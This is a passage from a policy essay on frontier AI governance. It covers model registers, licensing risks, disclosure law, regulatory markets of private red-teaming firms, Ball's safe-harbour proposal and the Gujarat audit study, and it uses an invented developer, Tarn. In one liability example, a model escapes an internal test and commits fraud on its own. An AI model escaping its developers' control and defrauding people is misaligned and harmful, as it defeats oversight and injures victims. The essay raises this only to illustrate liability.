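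Registration also works better when companies need it to get something they want. A laboratory cannot obtain anthrax without a certificate, so it has a strong reason to complete the form and admit the inspectors. Some drug companies face similar pressure to report trial results. Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* explains that they must certify compliance when they apply to market certain products, and that knowingly making a false statement is a crime. This may be one reason why industry reports more reliably than universities do. A ban on using unregistered AI models would create the same kind of pressure. But the chemicals register shows that if any complete form is enough to enter the market, companies can submit poor data and still sell.

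Outsiders found many of the failures described here. DeVito and colleagues could measure compliance because ClinicalTrials.gov is public, and they built a website that names every overdue trial and its sponsor. McKernon and colleagues would, understandably, keep nearly all of an AI register confidential, so outsiders couldn't check compliance in the same way. The German study of chemicals suggests a compromise. A government could let an independent institute examine a random sample of the confidential entries and publish how many were wrong, without revealing what any developer had filed.

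## Would registration lead to licensing, favour large firms or expose secrets?

Some critics worry about what a government could do once it had a list of models and a rule against using unlisted ones, though few object to the registration form itself. Others doubt that the list would contain useful information.

### From a list to a permit

The critics' main example is China. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) argues that China's algorithm register began as a light requirement that companies met after launching a service. Regulators then began to withhold approval until a model satisfied them on safety and ideology, which turned registration into licensing. Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, was writing about a planned US review of models before release, but his argument applies equally to a register. One administration might ask only for proof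 that a model won't help build cyber weapons, and a later one could ask why the model disagrees with federal policy.

China kept its after-launch filing and added a separate, stricter procedure for chatbots, but officials already had a working system to build on. US rules on dangerous pathogens tightened in a similar way. From 1997, laboratories had to register only if they shipped or received the listed agents. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended registration to laboratories that merely kept them and added background checks.

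Other registers have not turned into licensing schemes. US companies have had to register securities for some ninety years, and federal officials still cannot reject a share offering as a bad investment. The closest thing to AI licensing in the United States arose in June 2026 without any register. So a register is neither necessary for licensing nor sure to lead to it. It probably does make licensing easier to introduce after a shock, because the office, definitions and penalties already exist.

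McKernon and colleagues deny that their register is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing, limits on who may use the most powerful models, and compulsory off-switches among the policies it could support. They would want these only if evidence showed a need, but their intentions would not bind a later government. A better reply, following Just Security, is that Congress would have to vote for a compulsory permit scheme. But Hadfield's 2026 version already includes a power to suspend models that officials consider dangerous, so by enacting it Congress would grant much of what a licensing agency needs.

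Some people would welcome a move from registration to licensing. If a model could guide someone through making a pathogen, officials who received its registration on the morning of its release could not act on the filing. Conner, of the Center for American Progress, wants Congress to consider a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. McKernon and colleagues would wait until safety tests have matured.

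Loesel instead proposes voluntary testing by the government's standards office. But Anthropic was already taking part in this testing when the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two models, so keeping the system voluntary is not much protection either. The objection that registration would drift into licensing is strong against a register with a suspension power, but fairly weak against one whose office must accept every complete filing and ask a court to stop a model.

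### Using a filing against a disfavoured company

When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, the administration was already fighting the company in court over its designation as a "supply chain risk". Transformer wrote that it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

A register would give officials more material for such a dispute. Tarn's entry accurately reports that testers beat its safeguards in 3 of 200 attempts. A hostile official could call that a serious risk and suspend Tarn 3, while ignoring a rival whose safeguards failed in 6 of 200 attempts or were never tested. Some developers would respond by testing less. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) similarly argues that companies will share sensitive information only if they believe that neither the AI regulator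 nor a neighbouring agency will use it against them.

Supporters reply that officials can already act arbitrarily, and that a register would at least let a judge compare Tarn's entry with those of its rivals. No court could easily have done that in June 2026. A statute could also require officials to publish their reasons, apply the same threshold to every registered model and let a suspension lapse after, say, two weeks unless a court extended it.

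I'm not sure any of this would work fast enough.

Anthropic's customers regained access to their models in under three weeks. Few lawsuits are decided that quickly, so a suspension timed to spoil a launch could do its damage before a judge ruled. Most of the danger would be removed if officials could not suspend a model on their own authority.

### Trade secrets and spies

In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013, a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. In its complaint, the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025).

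A confidential register avoids most of this problem, because rivals would not see the filings. Companies would also have some recourse if officials disclosed them. In a 1984 case about pesticide registration, the US Supreme Court held that a company may be owed compensation when the government discloses trade secrets it had promised to protect.

Theft from a register is harder to deal with. Ball notes that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which would have run the Biden-era reporting scheme, was short of money and relied on outdated computer systems. A spy who broke in could collect entries from every frontier developer at once.

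How much the spy would gain depends on the entry. Tarn's parameter and token counts would show a rival how Tarn balanced size against data, which might save the rival a few experiments but wouldn't be enough to rebuild Tarn 3. The safety entry is more dangerous, because a description of an attack that worked also shows other attackers how to carry it out. McKernon and colleagues add that leaked training techniques could help careless developers build powerful models and could intensify races between companies.

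Developers' own computers hold all of this as well as the models, so they remain the better target. Officials could reduce the remaining risk by recording only how often attacks succeeded and reading the details at the developer's office. Ball would rather have a trusted private body handle such information, and points to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group through which developers already share some of it. That would protect companies from a hostile official, but the government would learn only what the members chose to tell it.

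### Can a government compel the information?

Under US law, a company that must publish information is being made to speak, so it can challenge the requirement under the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that the outcome often depends on which of three standards a court applies:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default for laws that dictate what someone must say. The government needs a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn law, and it rarely wins.
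- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The government needs a substantial interest and may not demand more than is necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test**, named after a 1985 case, applies to commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". Most of them survive.

The third standard has become harder to rely on. The Supreme Court refused in 2018 to apply it to notices about abortion, and courts have since struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. By that reasoning, a government probably could not make Tarn state that its model threatens human survival, since Hinton and LeCun disagree about that risk.

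In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block AB 2013 while xAI's case continued. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare models, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. But he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The Knight First Amendment Institute argued in a brief to the appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, that accurate facts about commercial products deserve the more relaxed standard. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad victory for xAI could endanger the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, although a lawyer on California's side expected the state to win. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

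The same appeals court gave a strong hint on 9 November, in a case about climate reporting. Under its ruling, California may require large companies to report their own greenhouse emissions and those from the energy they buy, though Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, called the ruling a setback for the state. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judges regarded these emissions figures as facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. They thought the state probably could not require figures on emissions by suppliers and customers, or a company's views on its climate-related financial risks. These were preliminary findings by a divided panel, and further appeals are likely.

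Most of the 2024 registration form falls on the safer side of that line, because parameters, compute and completed tests are facts about Tarn's own work. An estimate of the chance that Tarn 3 will cause a catastrophe would be more vulnerable, and a report on what strangers do with downloaded copies might be too.

Confidentiality would complicate the legal case for a register, because both rulings relied partly on the value of the information to customers or investors, who would not see a secret filing. The First Amendment still applies to confidential filings. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a Californian requirement to write reports on online risks to children, even though the state had promised to keep the reports confidential. But companies routinely send confidential figures to tax and banking authorities, and courts seldom treat that as a free speech problem. A narrow, factual register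 would probably survive, but its defenders would have less evidence than California had in the climate case. The judges there credited studies in which compulsory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent, and nobody has comparable results for AI.

### The price of a filing and the price of what follows

McKernon and colleagues mostly want facts that developers already have, so a filing should be cheap. If Tarn's engineers spend 80 hours collecting the figures, its safety and security staff spend 60, and its lawyers and managers spend another 60, the filing would cost $40,000 at $200 an hour. Two later checks of 20 hours each would add $8,000 a year.

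Training Tarn 3 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the training took about 208 million chip-hours and cost about $417 million. The filing adds roughly 0.01 percent to that cost.

Registration would add proportionally more to the costs of a biology start-up whose specialised model has to be registered at 10^23 FLOP. Training the model costs about $139,000 on the same assumptions, so a $40,000 filing would add 29 percent. A small company with a simple model might need only a quarter of the hours, but the filing would still add 7 percent. If twenty countries each required a different form, even the cheaper filings would together cost more than the training. McKernon and colleagues suggest that countries recognise one another's registrations, which would help the start-up far more than Tarn.

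Later duties could cost much more than registration. If Tarn 3 earns $50 million a month, a 30-day wait for approval would cost Tarn over a thousand times as much as the form. AEI, a free-market think tank, warns that government licensing could become a "competitive moat" that protects established companies from new ones. That is a plausible objection to licensing, but it applies to registration only if registration leads to licensing. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect that regulators who suspected developers of understating their compute in the register would want to audit their training, at considerable cost to both sides.

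Ball is less worried about AI companies seeking protection, because large technology firms have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. He expects more pressure from professions and industries that AI threatens, including lawyers, health care and the media. A central regulator would give them a "legal chokepoint" where they could lobby for rules, such as one requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's work. An office that only receives forms would give them little to lobby for. A shorter form for small developers would solve most of the start-up's problem.

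### Copies, strangers and foreign developers

Suppose Tarn had released Tarn 3 as an open-weight model, and a hobbyist posted a copy online without its safeguards. If Tarn had to register every copy, it would be responsible for what strangers did with the model. If everyone who modified the model had to register, officials would receive thousands of forms about harmless changes. Guha and colleagues find the same difficulty with legal liability, which could fall on the original developer or on whoever adapts the model.

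A reasonable compromise would let private copies rely on Tarn's entry but require a new entry from anyone who distributes a version with weaker safeguards or a new dangerous ability. That puts the duty on the right person, but that person, the hobbyist, is also the least likely to file. The hobbyist might even be unable to, because McKernon and colleagues would accept entries only from a legally recognisable entity, which rules out anonymous developers.

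Automatic checks wouldn't catch many of these copies. Software can compute a short fingerprint from a model's file and look it up in the register, but changing a single parameter produces a different fingerprint. The check would help honest customers avoid using an unregistered model by accident, but it wouldn't stop someone who wanted one.

Foreign developers may have no reason to cooperate. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the US voluntary framework leaves out open models. Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. The proposed ban on using unregistered models would at least apply to foreign developers' customers in the country that imposes it.

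Someone would still have to register foreign models. Under the EU's chemicals law, importers register foreign substances unless the maker appoints a representative in Europe. Similarly, the first cloud company to offer a Chinese model to local customers could register it. It could count the parameters and run safety tests, but it would know only what the developer had published about the training data and compute. Officials would then have to accept incomplete entries or ban models that local businesses already used.

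Regulators would need the register less for open-weight models, because they can download and test these models themselves. But they would still get no warning before a release, since a developer beyond their reach is unlikely to give one. Critics are largely right that a register offers little control over open-weight models, though it could still discourage careful businesses from using models that nobody will vouch for.

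### Would officials learn anything new?

Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute warns in its *Tracking AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that sweeping disclosure rules can burden developers without producing useful information. He would focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities.

The largest developers already publish a good deal, and the law firm ZwillGen notes that an ordinary model report can satisfy some of California's requirements. But companies are allowed to redact what they publish and to omit several basic facts.

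| Subject | What California makes developers publish | What a private filing would add |
|---|---|---|
| Size and compute | Nothing | Figures accurate to within 10 percent |
| Training data | General sources and an approximate size | Token count accurate to within 5 percent |
| Safety tests | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, from large developers | Methods, scores and successful attacks |
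| Security | General practices, from large developers | Protections for the particular model |

These gaps matter because a government relying on public estimates would have overestimated Anthropic's training compute, as outsiders did until Kaplan corrected them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think one of the main jobs of frontier AI regulation is to gather such evidence before the dangers are clear.

Thierer prefers incident reports, but companies may not send them. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing code, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks uncertainty about what the law covers may be partly to blame. A duty to register leaves less room for such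 doubt, because a model's release is much easier to define than a serious incident.

Registration would still miss some developers who set out to evade it. Few could hide a training run as large as Tarn 3's from the companies that supply chips and electricity, but a small group could train or modify a specialised model without anyone noticing. As a result, officials would learn most about the companies that were already easiest to find.

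## How would a regulatory market work, and would companies have to take part?

A register entry could show officials that Tarn had never tested Tarn 3 for hacking skill, but someone would still have to invent a good test and make Tarn take it. Hadfield and Clark want licensed private regulators to do this, and they would require Tarn to hire one. Ball, who took much of his inspiration from them, would let Tarn choose whether to hire one and would protect it from certain lawsuits if it did.

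### The compulsory version

The government would first decide what result it wanted. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, this could be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as a ban on hiring methods that put protected groups at an unjustified disadvantage. Companies and non-profits could then apply to become private regulators. To get a licence, they would have to show that their methods achieved the required result.

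Tarn would have to sign a contract with one of the licensed firms. Hadfield says a company in good standing with its private regulator would also be in good standing with the government, while a company without a regulator would face penalties. In 2019 Clark and Hadfield wanted the private regulator to write the detailed rules and to have the power to fine companies, require audits and even revoke their licences to operate. The 2026 article refers more loosely to fines and other requirements.

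If Tarn found its regulator slow or expensive, it could move to another. The regulators would compete on price and efficiency, but they would all have to deliver the same result, so in theory Tarn couldn't switch to one with a lower standard. The government would enforce this by checking what each regulator achieved. It might compare the accident rates of cars under different regulators, or search random samples of bank transactions for money laundering. If a regulator did badly, officials could attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it.

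This threat is believable only if other regulators can take over the clients. Hadfield and Clark therefore suggest that governments might limit each regulator's market share. Companies would also need to be able to switch regulators easily, for example by taking their data with them.

Private investors are supposed to fund the development of better tests because they hope to profit. Hadfield and Clark cite a 2024 estimate from Georgetown University that only 2 percent of AI research was about safety. A private regulator of self-driving cars might build a machine-learning system to search driving data for behaviour that leads to accidents. Investors could back several such ideas and accept that some would fail, which officials find harder to do with public money.

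In 2019 Clark and Hadfield imagined OpenAI's safety team leaving to start a private regulator. They also thought companies might share more data with such a regulator than with the government, because a contract could limit what the regulator did with it.

The design has changed little since then, but the argument for it has changed. The 2019 paper proposed that voluntary industry schemes might come first, with government oversight to follow. In a draft from April 2023, Hadfield and Clark argued that self-regulation doesn't make companies answer to the public. The main example in the 2026 article starts with a legal deadline for developers to hire a regulator. Hadfield and Clark now present the market as an addition to other kinds of regulation, and accept that it won't suit every use of AI.

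### How it differs from the alternatives

| Arrangement | Who decides the goal? | Who works out the method? | Can Tarn stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Tarn | Tarn | Yes |
| Industry standards | A committee, mostly of industry experts | The committee, or Tarn | Usually |
| Ordinary audit | Whoever wrote the standard | Tarn; the auditor only checks | Depends on the law |
| Direct regulation | Government | Government | No |
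| Performance-based regulation | Government | Tarn | No |
| Regulatory market | Government | The private regulator that Tarn chooses | No |

Hadfield describes the market as a refinement of performance-based regulation, in which the government sets a result and each company decides how to achieve it. If the government required that Tarn 3 not help terrorists make a pathogen, performance-based rules would leave Tarn to decide how to test for this. In a regulatory market, an outside firm would design the test and could spread the cost over all its clients.

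Companies can regulate themselves even when the law sets the goal, as with the European "right to be forgotten". This right lets people ask search engines to remove certain results about them, and the search engines judge the requests themselves. Clark and Hadfield cite Google's 2016 estimate that its internal panels were deciding nearly 600 claims a day. In a regulatory market, Google would have to follow an independent firm's procedures.

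Industry standards bodies compete mainly to write the one standard that everyone adopts. Clark and Hadfield worry that the winner then has less reason to improve it. FINRA, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision, is closer to what they propose, but it has no competitors, and the SEC must approve its rules.

### Attacks on commercial drones

Clark and Hadfield's original example uses drones. They suggest that a government could set a limit on the chance of malicious users getting into the drones' software, then test a private regulator's methods by trying to break in. The firms and figures below are invented to show how this might work.

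Suppose the government requires that no more than 2 percent of attacks by a skilled team push a drone off course for more than ten seconds. This outcome standard leaves the method open, so two private regulators, Kestrel and Heron, get licences with different methods.

Kestrel tries to keep attackers from learning how the AI works, since they can fool it more easily once they have studied it. It makes drone manufacturers encrypt the model and limit who can use it, which adds $90 to the cost of each drone. Heron monitors drones in flight, takes reports from the public about strange behaviour, and makes manufacturers install software that lands a drone when something looks wrong. This costs $30 a drone, so most manufacturers choose Heron.

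A year later the government reviews both licences. Its team attacks each regulator's drones 1,000 times, succeeding 12 times against Kestrel's and 31 times against Heron's. Heron's rate of 3.1 percent is over the limit, and if its true rate were only 2 percent, a result that bad would happen by chance little more than 1 percent of the time. Officials give Heron six months to improve. Heron makes its landing software react faster, which raises the cost to $50, and passes the next test. Manufacturers can then get the required safety for $40 less per drone than Kestrel charges, which gives Kestrel a reason to look for a cheaper method.

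If Heron had failed again, it would have lost its licence and its clients would have had to move to Kestrel or another regulator. If the market had only two regulators, officials might hesitate to revoke Heron's licence because that would leave Kestrel with a monopoly.

The review also works only because the government can repeat the attack many times. With 100 attacks instead of 1,000, a regulator whose true rate was exactly 2 percent would have about a one in three chance of exceeding the limit. Regulators might learn what the government's team usually tries and prepare only for those attacks, so the team would have to keep changing its methods.

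### Tests for biological weapons risk

By 2026, Hadfield and Clark used drones only for a few short illustrations and built their main example around red-teaming. In it, the government would announce when it expected to license independent red-teaming firms, and a date by which every developer of a frontier model, including open-weight models, must have a contract with one. A panel of experts would then decide which firms received a licence.

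The panel would begin with a general principle: a firm's tests should give "high confidence" that terrorists and other non-state groups could not use a model to get better at making the pathogens and toxins on an official US list, even with the best known methods of attack. The panel would advise applicants, judge the first group, and then re-examine licensed firms fairly often. Over time it could add more detailed requirements or numerical measures.

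Tarn would pay one of these firms to test Tarn 3. Non-profit groups such as METR and Apollo Research already do similar work. Hadfield and Clark expect such groups to raise much larger donations or become businesses once the law guarantees them customers.

This is a harder case than drones. Officials can count how many drones go off course, but they can't wait for biological attacks and then compare the private regulators' records. They would have to judge the quality of the tests, which is much closer to the technical work the market was supposed to spare them.

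It also leaves an important political choice to the panel, which would decide what counts as "high confidence". This is still better than leaving the choice to a private standards committee, because the panel's experts would work for a government that voters can remove. If there were a way to measure the risk, elected officials could set the tolerable level themselves.

### One regulator in several countries

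Governments often try to spare companies from conflicting rules by agreeing on common ones, but this can take a long time. An effort to harmonise rules for medical devices began in 1992 and had not produced a common system after twenty years. Hadfield and Clark would instead let countries keep their own rules and share private regulators.

They illustrate this with an example in which seven firms check whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups of people. Firms 1 to 3 examine the training data, firms 4 to 6 run statistical tests on the results, and firm 7 asks jury-like panels to judge test cases. Canada licenses all seven. Japan licenses only the first six because it distrusts the panels, and the United Arab Emirates licenses only the last four because it distrusts checks on training data.

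A company that hires firm 1 can sell in Canada and Japan. One that hires firm 4 can sell in all three countries, and one that hires firm 7 must either not sell in Japan or pay for a second regulator. Each country can still set its own target for fairness, so a company might have to meet three different targets, but it could use one kind of test for all of them. A small country could also benefit from methods that firms had developed for larger markets.

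The authors admit that countries would not be entirely free in choosing which regulators to license. For example, a company that used firm 7 might lobby Japan to license that firm. In 2019 Clark and Hadfield also warned that if every government relied on the others to supervise the regulators, perhaps none would do it properly.

Facial recognition is a convenient example because a system that works badly in Canada mostly harms people in Canada. But if the UAE licensed a careless regulator and a model then helped someone make a pathogen, people in Japan could die too. For such dangers, countries would need to agree on at least a minimum result, which would bring back much of the problem the scheme was meant to avoid.

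Hadfield and Clark hope the approach could work even between the United States and China, since each country could license only the regulators it trusted. But a regulator licensed in both might learn a great deal about each country's best models, and neither government seems likely to accept that.

### Where the design could fail

The main difficulty for frontier AI is that private regulators would have few developers as customers. Hadfield and Clark concede that a market will struggle if only two or three companies make a particular kind of AI. When they argue that supervising private regulators would be easier than supervising developers, they imagine 1,000 developers and five or ten regulators. Each regulator would then have 100 to 200 clients and could lose a few without much harm.

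The frontier has far fewer developers. American officials expected their reporting rule to cover fifteen at most. With fifteen developers, five regulators would have three clients each, on average, and each could lose a third of its business by annoying one developer. If the government revoked one regulator's licence, three leading developers would need a new regulator at once. Regulators could reduce this dependence by also serving smaller or foreign AI companies. Still, the design seems better suited to drones or hiring software than to the frontier models in its main example.

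Fees from the regulated companies would pay some of the cost of regulation, but the government would still have to pay for supervising the regulators. Hadfield and Clark cite credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX as examples of what can happen when such supervision is weak. They add that no design can make up for a government that is unwilling to regulate its technology companies.

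Too much intervention could also be a problem. After a serious accident, legislators might dictate the regulators' methods. If companies expected this, they might not bother to cooperate with a private regulator that could soon lose its authority. Adding a layer of private regulators could also make the system harder to understand and easier for dishonest companies to exploit. And a regulatory market would do little about people who download and misuse open-weight models.

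In April 2024 the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, which Hadfield used to direct, invited 33 experts to work out how to put the idea into practice. They came from government, large technology companies, firms that test AI, non-profit groups and universities, according to The Hill Times' *How AI regulation can drive Canada's economic future* (2025). The institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* summarises the obstacles they found.

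Governments did not yet have clear goals for safe AI, which is a serious gap because the licences depend on those goals. They also needed more technical expertise and faster procedures. The market would also need a licensing system, clear guidance and insurance to help manage the risks. The participants wanted pilot projects to test the licensing process and evaluation methods before governments relied on them.

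The institute treats these as tasks to complete and no longer questions whether the model can work. A workshop about how to build a regulatory market is poor evidence that one can work. In the institute's Canadian example, the telecoms company TELUS arranged for a private firm, Armilla AI, to test a customer service chatbot. This shows that a company can pay an outside firm to evaluate its AI for performance, bias and fairness. TELUS chose to do so, and the institute mentions no government target that the chatbot had to meet.

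Some of the same ideas now appear under the name "independent verification organisations". Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports on a workshop in Paris in February 2026, where Hadfield gave the opening talk and a panel discussed which incentives would help the verification business grow. Fathom wants to develop these organisations, so it is not a neutral observer. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he proposed his own incentive in 2025.

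### Ball's voluntary version

Under Ball's plan, a legislature would create a commission to license private bodies that would publish safety and security standards. A federal commission might include the heads of the US standards agency and the White House science office, along with members chosen by Congress and the president. The commission would check that each private body was competent and independent of the industry, but would have no broad power to make rules. To protect that independence, the law could limit the proportion of a body's staff who come from AI companies or make employees sell their stock in those companies.

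Tarn would not have to join the scheme. If it did, a private body would certify that it met the standards and audit it once a year. In return, Tarn would get a safe harbour from tort claims (lawsuits over injury or loss) when someone else caused the harm by misusing its models.

Suppose a criminal uses Tarn 3 to defraud 10,000 people. The victims could sue the criminal but not Tarn. They could sue Tarn if Tarn 3 escaped from a test inside the company and committed the fraud by itself. The protection would also not apply if Tarn had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would not cover claims under other laws, such as those on discrimination and consumer protection.

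Tarn could lose its protection in two ways. The private body could withdraw Tarn's certificate if Tarn broke the rules, or the commission could revoke the private body's licence, for example because it had ignored another client's violations. Revocation would end protection for all of that body's clients, which is meant to stop developers from crowding into the most lenient one. Ball calls revocation "a blunt instrument" and expects the commission to use it only after serious misconduct.

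Ball names Hadfield and Clark among his main sources, but he leaves out the part of their design that gives the public control. Under his plan, each private body would decide what a high standard of care meant, and the commission would not have to set a required result. Legislators might later add targets, such as a maximum number of harmful incidents. Competing firms might well produce better tests, but voters would have little more say over the level of risk than they have now.

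Ball sees the voluntary element as an experiment. Some people think lawsuits already control AI companies well enough, and with less burden than regulation. If they are right, developers can stay out of the scheme and accept the risk of being sued. Ball would prefer a federal law, but a state could also adopt the plan, since the private bodies could work across state lines.

### When would a developer join?

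The bargain's value to a developer depends on how much it expects to lose in court. The developer's average yearly saving is the yearly chance of a claim, multiplied by the cost of the claim and by the share of that cost the safe harbour removes. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Developer and protection | Chance of a claim each year | Average cost | Share removed | Yearly saving | Yearly cost of certification | Joins? |
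|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn, full safe harbour | 2% | $1 billion | 80% | $16 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Tarn, no protection for the largest disasters | 2% | $1 billion | 40% | $8 million | $10 million | No |
| Start-up that could pay at most $50 million | 2% | $50 million | 80% | $0.8 million | $2 million | No |

The full safe harbour removes only 80 percent of the cost here, because a court might find Tarn grossly negligent or the private body might lose its licence.

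Tarn joins in the first case because it saves $6 million a year. But if the private body added a useful test that raised the yearly cost of certification from $10 million to $18 million, Tarn would do better to leave. The value of the reward therefore limits how strict a voluntary scheme can be, whereas Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could make expensive demands without Tarn leaving the system altogether.

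Other benefits could raise that limit. Ball thinks a certificate might help developers sell to large companies, especially in regulated industries. If the certificate brought Tarn an extra $5 million in profit, Tarn would accept costs of up to $21 million. Tarn might also pay more than the average saving to avoid a small chance of a ruinous judgment, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim.

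The start-up stays out because it has only $50 million to lose. If its model caused $1 billion of harm, it would go bankrupt after paying that much, so neither the threat of lawsuits nor protection from them would influence it much. Ball's plan is for frontier developers, most of which have far more money. But a small company with a specialised biology model might be just as dangerous and have no reason to sign up.

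### Weaker deterrence and unpaid victims

A safe harbour also gives Tarn less reason to buy safeguards after it joins. Suppose a new filter would cost $3 million a year and cut the chance of a claim from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. Without protection, the filter would save Tarn an average of $5 million, so Tarn would buy it. With 80 percent protection, it would save only $1 million, and Tarn would buy it only if the private body insisted. The private bodies would have to find and require the safeguards that fear of lawsuits would otherwise have encouraged.

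Victims of misuse would also be worse off, since the criminal who harmed them will often be impossible to find or unable to pay. In the first row of the table, Tarn's payments fall by an average of $16 million a year. Ball reports that only about half of the money from tort cases reaches victims, so they would lose about $8 million a year. His plan has no fund to make up that loss.

That fits badly with his argument elsewhere that it would be unjust for taxpayers to bear the whole burden of dealing with AI crime. He accepts that any sound system must make developers bear the costs of harm "to at least some meaningful extent". Developers would pay for certification, but none of that money would go to the people harmed.

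Ball replies that tort law does this job badly. Most cases end in a settlement or dismissal, so other developers learn little from them about what the law requires. When juries do decide, they may award very different sums for similar injuries. Judges and juries without technical knowledge would write the first safety standards for AI, in the order that accidents happened to reach court, and one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months. Ball notes that in the 1980s, fear of unpredictable lawsuits left vaccine makers, day-care centres and even local governments struggling to get insurance.

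Lawyers also have reason to sue whoever has the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, a Chinese start-up's AI agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business had deployed Manus and harmed someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest target for an American lawsuit, even if it had done little to cause the harm. He also thinks lawsuits would be especially hard on developers of open-weight models. They can never control misuse as well as a company that keeps its model on its own computers, so a court might always find that they could have done more.

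Ball argues more broadly that AI is becoming basic infrastructure. People can't sue the phone company when a fraudster makes calls, or the power company when a burglar uses an electric drill. He thinks making the developer of a general intelligence pay for everything people did with it would be like making the developer pay for the harms of civilisation.

The comparison is limited because a phone line only carries the fraudster's message, while a model may write it, choose the victims and answer their questions, and its developer can train it to refuse. Ball also points out that phone and electricity companies are among the most heavily regulated in America. They can't opt out of that regulation, whereas Tarn could opt out of Ball's scheme. The case for protecting developers from lawsuits is therefore stronger where the oversight is compulsory.

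A legislature could also offer less protection. Ball suggests ending the safe harbour above a certain level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage, or replacing it with a rebuttable presumption. Under the presumption, the court would begin by assuming that Tarn had taken reasonable care, but victims could still win by proving that it hadn't. Ball expects some developers would refuse to join on those terms, as Tarn does in the second row of the table.

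The first version of California's SB 813, from 2025, also contained a liability clause. Under some clauses of this kind, certification would end a victim's case, so a careless but certified developer would pay nothing unless its carelessness was extreme. Other clauses would only make the case harder to win, and the victim's lawyers could still try to show that the developer didn't deserve its certificate.

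Another option is to keep the full safe harbour but make certified developers pay into a fund for victims. Ball cites a federal programme for people injured by vaccines, which by one estimate delivers 85 percent of its money to victims. In the invented example, Tarn gains $6 million a year from joining, so it could pay almost that much into a fund and still benefit. At the vaccine programme's rate, victims would receive about $5.1 million of it. They would probably get the money sooner than from a court, but it would be less than the $8 million they had lost, unless the audits also prevented some of the harm.

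## What happened when other industries relied on private certifiers?

In both versions of the regulatory market, Tarn would choose and pay the firm that judges it. Factories, bond issuers, implant makers and listed companies have long chosen and paid their own inspectors in the same way. The best evidence on how this arrangement works comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed it for some factories, chosen at random.

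### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring yearly environmental audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. Each audit team needed four qualified people, had to be recertified every two years, and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No audit firm could keep the same client for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports and close plants that filed no report. But officials thought the reports were so unreliable that they hardly reviewed them. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile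 plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that they judged subject to the audit rule, most of them textile factories. They randomly put 233 plants under new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

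- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A common pool, not the plant, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of real measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

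Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of the plants under the old rules and found much more pollution than the auditors had reported. Auditors reported that only 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Auditors also reported 73 percent of particle readings as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the colleges found only 19 percent in that range. Apparently the auditors were inventing readings that were low enough to pass but not suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, the auditors reported about 85 percent of readings within the limits, while the colleges found 56 percent.

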